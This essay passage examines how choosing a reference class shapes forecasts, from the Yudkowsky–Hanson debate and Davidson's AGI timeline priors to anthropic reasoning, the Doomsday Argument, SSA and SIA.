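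Yudkowsky called this kind of exchange "reference class tennis". He would have chosen a class with two members, the origin of life and the arrival of human design alongside evolution, which suggests that people who expect things to go on much as before will be badly wrong. But he declined to join the exchange, arguing that whatever happened, people could say afterwards that AI had resembled the origin of life, the invention of farming or a failed prophecy, and this would not have helped them choose a class beforehand.

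He accepted the outside view for homework and Christmas shopping, where the many past cases are "no more dissimilar to the next case than to each other". He thought self-improving AI had no such set of past cases, so he preferred to reason about causes and make only weak, vague predictions.

This limit is a good reason to trust the students' records more than a comparison between farming and AI, but it doesn't provide a way to measure similarity. Textbook teams differ in subject, country and decade, and someone has to judge that these differences matter less than what the teams have in common. Causal reasoning also depends on past cases, because we drew our ideas about what makes intelligence grow from them.

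Hanson made a similar point in the comments under Yudkowsky's post. He described the inside and outside views as the ends of a continuum. Outside views use abstractions based on surface features that are widely known to be useful, while inside views use abstractions based on hidden features and longer chains of inference. Hanson proposed that people openly compare abstractions by their reliability, ambiguity and past performance, and he wanted Yudkowsky to defend "intelligence" and "self-improving" in this way. He also objected that he had spent more time than most on Yudkowsky's arguments and had never tried to end the discussion. Yudkowsky agreed that Hanson usually didn't try to end discussions, but stood by his complaint about one of Hanson's posts, which had treated arguments for an exception as excuses.

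Hanson's proposal is more practical because it gives the two sides something to investigate. For AI, however, there is little to find, because few people have tried to forecast anything with the abstraction "self-improving", and "growth mode" has only a handful of instances. The two men soon disagreed about first contact with aliens too. Hanson thought the obvious reference class was previous contacts. Yudkowsky asked why one shouldn't instead extend the trend towards more peaceful contact as technology advances, and so expect extremely peaceful aliens.

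Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI forecaster, concluded that people should stop using the term "outside view". In *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), he listed methods he had heard people call by that name, including extending a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to surveys of experts and distrusting ideas that sound like science fiction. His lists of outside and inside views both included the same model of when advanced AI would arrive. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class, and he worried that people trusted the rest because of experiments that had tested something else. He suggested naming the specific method instead, and kept "reference class" for large samples of closely similar cases. By that standard, Hanson's jumps are an analogy rather than a reference class.

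A critical reviewer replied that misuse of a word is a poor reason to abandon it, and that remembering to take an outside view had often improved the reviewer's own judgments. Another commenter found it useful to distinguish reasoning based on patterns from reasoning based on mechanisms, provided the label "outside" didn't imply scientific backing. That seems a fair compromise, though Kokotajlo's replacement terms have the advantage that a listener learns whether there is a dataset to check.

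### A forecast of AI from four reference classes

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, published by the funder Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) tried to forecast mainly from reference classes when researchers would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI here means software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. Davidson deliberately ignored how close AGI seemed to be and imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research is usually said to have begun. Each year this person heard only how much effort had gone into AI and that AGI had not arrived. Davidson asked what probability this person should give, in 2021, to AGI arriving by the end of 2036.

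The basic model treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Suppose the chance in the first year of research was 1/X. Davidson usually assumed "one virtual success", which means that the forecaster starts out as if they had already seen X trials, one of them successful. After n years of failure, the chance for the next year is then 1/(X + n). By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the chance that the next 16 years would also fail was

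(X + 63)/(X + 64) × (X + 64)/(X + 65) × … × (X + 78)/(X + 79) = (X + 63)/(X + 79).

The chance of at least one success, and so of AGI by 2036, was therefore 16/(X + 79).

| Chance of AGI in the first year | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | 20% |
| 1/50 | 12% |
| 1/100 | 9% |
| 1/300 | 4% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% |

The first row is Laplace's rule of succession, which he used to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow from only the number of days it has risen so far. The rule starts by treating every possible chance of success as equally likely, which makes the first trial a coin toss. This is absurd for AI. In 1956 it would have implied a 91% chance of AGI within ten years if each trial were a year long, or 99% if each were a month long. The probability depends on whether we assume ignorance about years or months, just as it depends for the square on whether we treat every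 side length or every area as equally likely.

Davidson therefore used reference classes to choose X:

| Reference class | Suggested chance of AGI in the first year | Davidson's view of the class |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000; cautious estimate 1/300, optimistic estimate 1/50 | Most informative |
| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on stricter assumptions | Weakly informative |
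| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least informative |

The estimates for the class at the top drew on a list of 11 scientific and technological achievements, which took a median of 75 years. All 11 were successes, so the list can't show how often such efforts fail, and Davidson lowered the cautious estimate to allow for this. The class of technologies under development in 2020 served as a check on the method. If it predicted several transformations within a decade when applied to ten of them, its probabilities would be too high. For the class of transformative technologies, Davidson assumed there had been only two in history and allowed that there might be no real precedent. Conjectures had the best data but seemed least like AGI, so the usual trade-off between a narrow class and reliable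 statistics was especially severe here.

Davidson considered all these arguments fairly weak and settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100. His best guess was 1/300, which gives the 4% in the table.

The overall estimate was 8%, because Davidson also tried other definitions of a trial. One counted each 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers, and gave 8%. Another counted increases in the computing power used to train the largest systems, and gave 15%. Both quantities were growing quickly, so the years to 2036 would contain many trials. Davidson gave each of the three definitions a weight of 30% and put the remaining 10% on AGI being impossible. The weighted sum is

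0.3 × 4% + 0.3 × 8% + 0.3 × 15% = 8.1%.

The full calculation also allowed for a later start to serious research and adjusted the intuitively chosen weights for the failures so far, but the result stayed at about 8%. Other inputs that Davidson found plausible gave results from 1% to 18%.

Hájek and Hanson both reviewed Davidson's report. It doesn't solve what Hájek called the epistemological problem, but it shows how much each choice of reference class affects the results. Davidson described those results as reasonable degrees of belief rather than objective chances, and expected readers to adjust them for other evidence.

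By 2026 that adjustment had become very large. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, the calendar-year formula gives a chance of 10/(X + 79) for the ten years to 2036. With X at 300, the chance falls from 4.2% to 2.6%. The formula counts each year from 2021 to 2026 as another failure, no matter how much AI improved that year.

Forecasters who take that improvement into account expect much earlier dates. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa published a forecast in METR's *Notes*, a page of short research updates from an organisation that evaluates AI systems. His eight-parameter model predicts that AI will automate 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. In a survey about progress in 2025, described by the research group Epoch AI, half of 421 forecasters expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and 90% expected them by 2040. These forecasts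 predict slightly different things from Davidson's. The survey also recruited mainly through a newsletter and social media posts about AI, so its respondents are an unusual class of forecasters.

### What forecasters expected in 2022

Some forecasts of AI are now old enough to check. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting competitions, and 80 experts. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reports the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened in AI:

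| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more so, and overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the two groups had forecast 0.32 million and 0.60 million respectively. Assuming that people are generally too optimistic about new technology would have improved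 the climate forecasts but made the AI forecasts worse.

The superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Accuracy on these questions did not correlate with their views about the risk of human extinction or other long-run catastrophes.

The probabilities alone don't show that forecasters got AI wrong by relying too much on base rates. Someone could give the olympiad medal a 2% chance because past progress had been slow, because of a theory about what language models can't do, or because they hadn't followed the field. Simple outside views also did well in the tournament as a whole, where individual forecasters failed to beat either a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

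Some respondents in Epoch AI's survey, a different group, explained their forecasts. On Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills, the best score was 35% when they made their forecasts. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 62%, and the result was 82%. The inside view made these forecasts too low, as some respondents had stressed how hard the test was instead of extending its trend, and others had expected AI companies to avoid reporting high scores. For the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the past trend was misleading. Many respondents assumed that revenue would again grow two- or threefold in a year. The median forecast was $16 billion a year, and the result was $30.4 billion.

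### The period of a trend is a reference class

Someone who extends a trend has to decide when it began, and that choice also selects a class of past cases. OpenAI recently published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

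A forecaster would expect a fall of 0.022 over the next year based on the earlier period alone, 0.156 based on the months since February alone, and between 0.04 and 0.05 based on the average over the whole record. The recent period resembles next year most closely, but it is short and contains few models, so estimates from it are less reliable, as with any narrow class.

It is also unclear why the recent models are better. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, then solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, 2026 was a year of catching up, and forecasters who treat it as typical will expect too much. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an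 artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of text.

The same choice arises with METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer record. Over two years, the time horizon would grow by a factor of about 11 if it doubled every 210 days, and about 42 if it doubled every 135 days.

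Past data can help with the choice. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to part of the record for each of four measures of AI ability, then compared how well they predicted the rest. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. This method is close to Cheng's proposal for courts, where each side must show that its classes predict better than the other side's. It gives a reason to prefer one curve to another, but it can't show whether the cause of the acceleration will last.

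Forecasters can divide the record by company as well as by date. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of AI abilities had risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, points out that this acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Progress in Anthropic's models did not speed up in 2024, but it did by a similar amount in late 2025. Many people attribute the later change to coding agents that help to develop AI. But nostalgebraist notes that progress in the industry's best models did not speed up twice. Each company sped up once, and Anthropic may have done so later because it started large-scale reasoning training after OpenAI did.

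## Which observers to count in anthropic reasoning and the Doomsday Argument

People who forecast a railway or a new technology choose a class of past cases. In anthropic reasoning, people treat their own existence or place in history as evidence, so they have to choose a class of observers that includes them.

An observation selection effect occurs when the way we get our evidence limits what that evidence can be. A telephone poll reaches only people with telephones, and astronomers can observe only a universe where they can live.

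In a 2002 book that includes the chapter *Observation Selection Theory*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a rule for handling such effects, the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA). Under this rule, you should reason as if you were a random sample from all observers who actually exist in your reference class. In one of his thought experiments, the whole world is a dungeon with a hundred cells and one prisoner in each. Ninety cells are blue on the outside and ten are red. A prisoner who knows this but has never seen his cell from outside should be 90% confident that it is blue, since ninety of the prisoners would win if they all bet on blue.

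The answer would still be 90% if the prisoners had been in their cells since birth rather than being assigned to them at random. SSA is a rule for setting credences before the evidence comes in. Under this rule, the probability of being a certain kind of observer, given that the world is a certain way, equals the share of such observers in the reference class.

The choice of reference class often makes no difference. Suppose ten of the blue cells hold polar bears. A prisoner knows that he isn't a bear, so his credence in blue is 80/90 whether or not bears count as observers. The choice matters when the number of observers depends on which hypothesis is true. In another of Bostrom's examples, a machine tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the machine creates one man with a black beard. If it lands heads, the machine creates two men in separate rooms, one with a black beard and one with a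 white beard. A man looks in the mirror and sees a black beard. How confident should he be that the coin landed tails?

The answer comes from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis H after we learn some evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

If the coin landed tails, the man is certain to have a black beard. If it landed heads, SSA gives him a probability of 1/2 of having one. Once he sees that his beard is black, the probability of tails is therefore (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 2/3. But if the machine puts a rock in the second room instead of a man, the probability is 1/2, because a rock is not an observer and he could not have found himself to be one. If the second room holds a chimpanzee or a Neanderthal, the probability depends on whether they belong in his reference class, even though he can see that he is neither.

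### The Doomsday Argument

The best-known application of this reasoning is the Doomsday Argument, which the astrophysicist Brandon Carter devised and the philosopher John Leslie developed. Bostrom (1996) explains it with two urns in *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument*. One urn holds ten numbered balls and the other a million, and you don't know which is which. You draw a ball at random from the left urn, and it is number 7. That draw is 100,000 times as likely from the small urn, so you should be 99.999% sure that the left urn holds ten balls. The Doomsday Argument treats your birth rank, which is your place in the order of all human births, like the number on the ball.

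The argument starts from ordinary evidence about war, disease and asteroids. Suppose this evidence gives a 5% probability that 200 billion people will ever live and a 95% probability that 200 trillion will. (Considering only two totals keeps the arithmetic short.) Your birth rank is about 100 billion, which is possible on either hypothesis. The disputed premise is SSA, with everyone who will ever live as the reference class. It makes every rank equally likely, so the probability of having your particular rank is 1 in 200 billion if the smaller total is right, and 1 in 200 trillion if the larger one is. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the smaller total becomes

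(0.05 × 1/200 billion) / (0.05 × 1/200 billion + 0.95 × 1/200 trillion) ≈ 0.98.

So the risk has risen from 5% to 98%. The result still depends on the other evidence, which sets the prior probability. If the prior had been 0.001%, the result would have been about 1%. The argument also concerns the number of births, not dates, so a small population could last a very long time.

Bostrom argues that your birth rank counts as evidence even though you have always known roughly when you live, because what matters is whether you have taken the evidence fully into account, not when you acquired it. He imagines an amnesia chamber, in which you have forgotten your rank. If you then learned that it was above 200 billion, you would be certain of the larger total, so learning that it is lower must count in favour of the smaller one.

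The result depends heavily on the reference class. If humanity lasts long enough for 200 trillion people to be born, the later ones may have redesigned bodies or minds that run on computers, and it isn't obvious that they belong in our class. The table keeps the priors and birth rank fixed and varies only how many of the people born after the first 200 billion are included in the class.

| Later people who count | Size of the class if humanity totals 200 trillion | Probability that humanity totals 200 billion |
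|---|---|---|
| All | 200 trillion | 98% |
| 10% | 20.2 trillion | 84% |
| 1% | 2.2 trillion | 37% |
| None | 200 billion | 5% |

### Whether each class predicts only its own end

Leslie thought the choice of reference class mattered little. Someone interested in the future of two-armed humans could count only those, and someone interested in our three-armed or godlike descendants could count them too. On this view, the Doomsday Argument gives a prediction only about the end of whichever class is counted.

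That removes some apparent conflicts, since two-armed humans could die out long before their descendants do. But it doesn't remove the conflict in the table, where every row gives a probability for the same event. Bostrom also pointed out that two classes may be bound to end together. Suppose you are sure that people who know who discovered the structure of DNA will exist for as long as humanity does, and that there will be 10 billion of them if humanity totals 200 billion and 100 trillion if it totals 200 trillion. With a prior of 0.1% for the smaller total, the class of all humans gives that total a 50% probability, while the narrower class gives it 91%. Leslie suggested adjusting the priors to suit the class, but the priors come from evidence about war and asteroids, which is the same for both classes.

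Kevin Korb and Jonathan Oliver raised several objections to the Doomsday Argument in 1999. In one, only a thousand people will ever live, and each guesses that the final population will be at most twice their own birth rank. Only 501 are right, hardly better than tossing a coin. Bostrom replied that they had picked the tightest guess the argument could support. If each person guesses at most thirty times their own rank, 967 are right.

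Another of their objections depends on the reference class. If you number the minutes of your life from the moment you first hear of the Doomsday Argument, you are now at a very early minute, so by the same reasoning you should expect to die before you finish reading their article. Bostrom replied that the prior probability of dying in the next half hour is tiny, and that nobody had justified a class containing only the minutes after you hear of the argument. The class also leaves out other people, whose lifespans we know a lot about.

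Leaving out observers can distort the original argument as well. Suppose we knew of a million alien species with 200 billion members each and another million with 200 trillion each. If all of them belong in our reference class, finding yourself human multiplies the odds that humanity is one of the large species by a thousand, because large species contain a thousand times as many observers. Your low birth rank then divides those odds by a thousand, which returns the probability to 5%. If we don't know how many species are large, though, the argument applies again, because your low birth rank is then evidence that most species are short-lived.

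These replies answer Korb and Oliver's examples, but they don't determine which minutes or species belong in the class. At the end of his book, Bostrom admitted that the reference class might still conceal "deep enigmas".

### Classes that are too wide or too narrow

Including every observer who ever lives in the reference class has strange consequences. In *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*, Bostrom (2001) imagines the first two humans, who know that if Eve becomes pregnant they will have billions of descendants. A serpent argues that they needn't worry about pregnancy. If Eve doesn't become pregnant, they are certain to be among the first two people, since there will be no others. If she does, the chance of being so early is about one in a billion. Under SSA, a 50% prior probability of pregnancy therefore falls to about one in a billion.

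Adam can use the same reasoning to hunt. He and Eve firmly resolve to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave. The chance of such a deer appearing on an ordinary morning is one in 10,000. After making the resolution, Adam should be 99.999% sure that one will appear.

In a version set in 2100, an all-powerful world government called UN++ learns that a damaging burst of gamma rays has a 90% chance of reaching us. UN++ decides that if the burst comes, it will found enough space colonies to multiply the total number of humans who ever live by a thousand. Under SSA, the probability of the burst then falls below 1%.

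Bostrom denied that these cases imply psychic powers. Adam's resolution gives him evidence that the deer will appear but doesn't cause it to, just as a falling barometer is evidence of rain but doesn't cause it. We would expect no deer, because we know that many people were born after Adam. He reasons correctly from what he knows and is misled because his position is so unusual. Bostrom still found the advice to Adam and Eve hard to accept, so he looked for an alternative to the universal class.

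The opposite extreme is a class limited to observers whose experiences are indistinguishable from your own. This blocks the serpent's argument but also makes much of cosmology impossible. In a large enough universe, some observer will make each possible observation, if only because instruments fail or random motions of matter briefly form a deluded brain. Suppose the radiation left over from the early universe has a temperature of 2.7 kelvin on one theory and 3.1 on another, and our instruments show 2.7. Both theories imply that somebody sees that reading, and everybody in the narrow class sees it by definition. The reading is therefore equally probable on both theories and supports neither. It counts as evidence for 2.7 only if the class includes observers with other readings, so that ours is typical on the first theory and very unusual on the second.

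### Observer-moments and Bostrom's answer

Bostrom's solution in *Observation Selection Theory* is to sample brief stretches of an observer's life, which he calls observer-moments. You reason as if your present observer-moment were randomly selected from all the observer-moments in its reference class. A man with no lasting memory who spends two hours in one room and one hour in another should, at any moment, assign a probability of 2/3 to being in the first room.

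A person reasoning with observer-moments can also use different reference classes at different times. Suppose the bearded men spend an hour in the dark, not knowing the colour of their beards, and then an hour with the lights on. If all their observer-moments belong to one class, a man who sees that his beard is black gives tails a probability of 2/3, as before. But once the lights are on, he could use a class containing only observer-moments in which a man knows his beard is black. Whichever way the coin landed, every observer-moment in that class has the same evidence as his, so his probability of tails stays at 1/2.

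In the same way, we may leave observers of the distant future out of our reference class, which removes the Doomsday Argument's shift toward early extinction. Eve may leave out her descendants because, unlike her, they know that she became pregnant. Bostrom's theory permits these choices but doesn't require them, so anyone willing to accept the serpent's advice can keep the universal class. He suspected that the choice would always be partly subjective, as it is when reasonable people start with different priors about ordinary matters.

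He therefore judged anthropic inferences by how little they depend on the class. The inference to 2.7 kelvin works for any reasonable class even slightly wider than the narrowest one. The Doomsday Argument works only if people in a distant and perhaps very different future belong in the same class as us, so he considered it much weaker. This test is sensible, and the table shows that the argument fails it, but the test still relies on a judgment about which classes are reasonable.

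Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, rejects the comparison between choosing a reference class and choosing a prior. Neal thinks that including or excluding future people shouldn't affect what we believe about extinction, because that choice, unlike a prior, doesn't express a belief about the world.

Neal also gives a reason to doubt that different observers may use different reference classes. Suppose theory A implies that there are 10 humans and 10 Martians, theory B implies 100 humans and 10 Martians, and the two theories are equally plausible. As many humans as possible are paired with a Martian companion. A paired human who counts only humans was certain to have a companion on A but had a 1 in 10 chance on B, so she gives A a probability of 91%. Her companion, who counts only Martians, was certain to be paired on either theory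 and stays at 50%. They can share everything they know and still disagree. If both count humans and Martians together, they agree on 85%. Someone who follows Bostrom could accept this as a further restriction on the choice of class, but a person would then have to know who all the possible companions are before choosing a class.

### The Self-Indication Assumption

Another response, the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), makes the choice of reference class irrelevant. Under SIA, you should treat your own existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist, so a hypothesis with twice as many observers gets twice the weight.

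Let P(A) be the prior probability of hypothesis A, N the number of observers it puts in your class, and D the number of those who have exactly your evidence. Under SSA, the weight of A is P(A) × D/N. SIA multiplies this by N:

P(A) × N × D/N = P(A) × D.

Because N no longer appears, any class gives the same result as long as it includes everyone who could have your evidence, and there is no doomsday shift. SIA first raises the odds against the smaller total from 19 to 1 to 19,000 to 1, because the larger total contains a thousand times as many people. Learning your birth rank then returns the odds to 19 to 1, which gives the smaller total its original 5% probability.

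This double adjustment is clearly right in Bostrom's four-building example. Three buildings have a sleeping person on each of their 100 floors, and a fourth has sleepers on only its first three. An experimenter picks a building at random and wakes everyone in it. The chance of picking a full building is 75%, but a person who wakes up should raise her estimate to 99%, since 300 of the 303 sleepers are in full buildings. If she then finds that she is on the second floor, she should lower it back to 75%. If she made only the second adjustment, she would get 8%.

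Leslie objected that the sleepers exist whether or not anyone wakes them, while merely possible people do not exist. No one could discover that they had failed to exist, so he thought existing can't be surprising in the way waking up is. Bostrom came to agree in the case of a world that contains only the people a single coin toss creates.

He also thought SIA had an unacceptable consequence, which he illustrated with the Presumptuous Philosopher. Physicists are about to run a simple experiment to decide between two equally plausible theories, one implying a trillion trillion observers and the other a trillion times as many. A philosopher tells them not to bother, because SIA already makes the second theory a trillion times as likely. Neal notes that almost no experimental result could change such a person's mind, because the chance of fraud or error in the experiment is far greater than one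 in a trillion. If one theory implies infinitely many observers and the other doesn't, SIA makes the infinite one certain.

This is a serious problem, but a defender of SSA with a wide reference class is in a weak position to object to it, because that view implies that UN++ can rule out a gamma-ray burst by passing a resolution.

Neal wants to drop both assumptions. He would have people condition on everything they remember, which takes the rule of using all one's evidence to its limit. The evidence is that someone with exactly these memories exists, not that this person is you. Suppose researchers recruit you for an experiment with anywhere from 1 to 20 subjects, each number being equally likely. Someone with your exact memories is about 20 times as likely to turn up among 20 subjects as in a group of one. The probability of n subjects is therefore n/210, the same as under SIA, but Neal's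 method doesn't need a reference class. On this approach, the Doomsday Argument fails because people with our memories are just as likely to exist now whether or not trillions more follow.

The method has trouble in a universe so large that someone with your exact memories is almost certain to exist on every theory. You then can't use your memories to favour one theory over another, the same problem that arose with the narrowest reference class. Neal sets such universes aside for most of his argument, warning that extreme thought experiments often produce false paradoxes. He accepts the philosopher's reasoning when the theories differ in how densely observers fill a universe of a given size, but thinks no clear conclusion follows when they differ in the size of the universe. Setting very large universes aside is reasonable in a thought experiment, but cosmologists take them and infinite universes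 seriously.

Adelstein, in *Alternatives to the self-indication assumption are doomed* (2024), argues that anyone who rejects SIA must accept the Doomsday Argument, along with even stranger conclusions. The amnesia chamber shows why the first part is plausible. Learning that your birth rank is low must raise the probability of the smaller total. For that probability to be 5% afterwards, you must have started with odds of 19,000 to 1 against the smaller total, which are exactly the odds SIA gives. If you started with lower odds against it, you would end up above 5%. Neal's method gives the same answer as SIA here, so it is hardly an alternative.

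Bostrom's changing classes are a rival approach, because what you believe after learning your rank no longer has to follow from what you believed before. But this can lead someone to make bets that are sure to lose money, as the example of the man with the beard shows. In the dark, he thinks that if his beard is black, the probability of tails is 2/3. He should therefore be willing to pay up to 67 cents for a bet that returns a dollar on tails, with a refund if his beard turns out to be white. When the lights come on and he sees a black beard, he gives tails a probability of 1/2 and should be willing to sell the same bet for 50 cents. He loses 17 cents however the coin landed, and he could have predicted in the dark that a black beard would lead to this loss.
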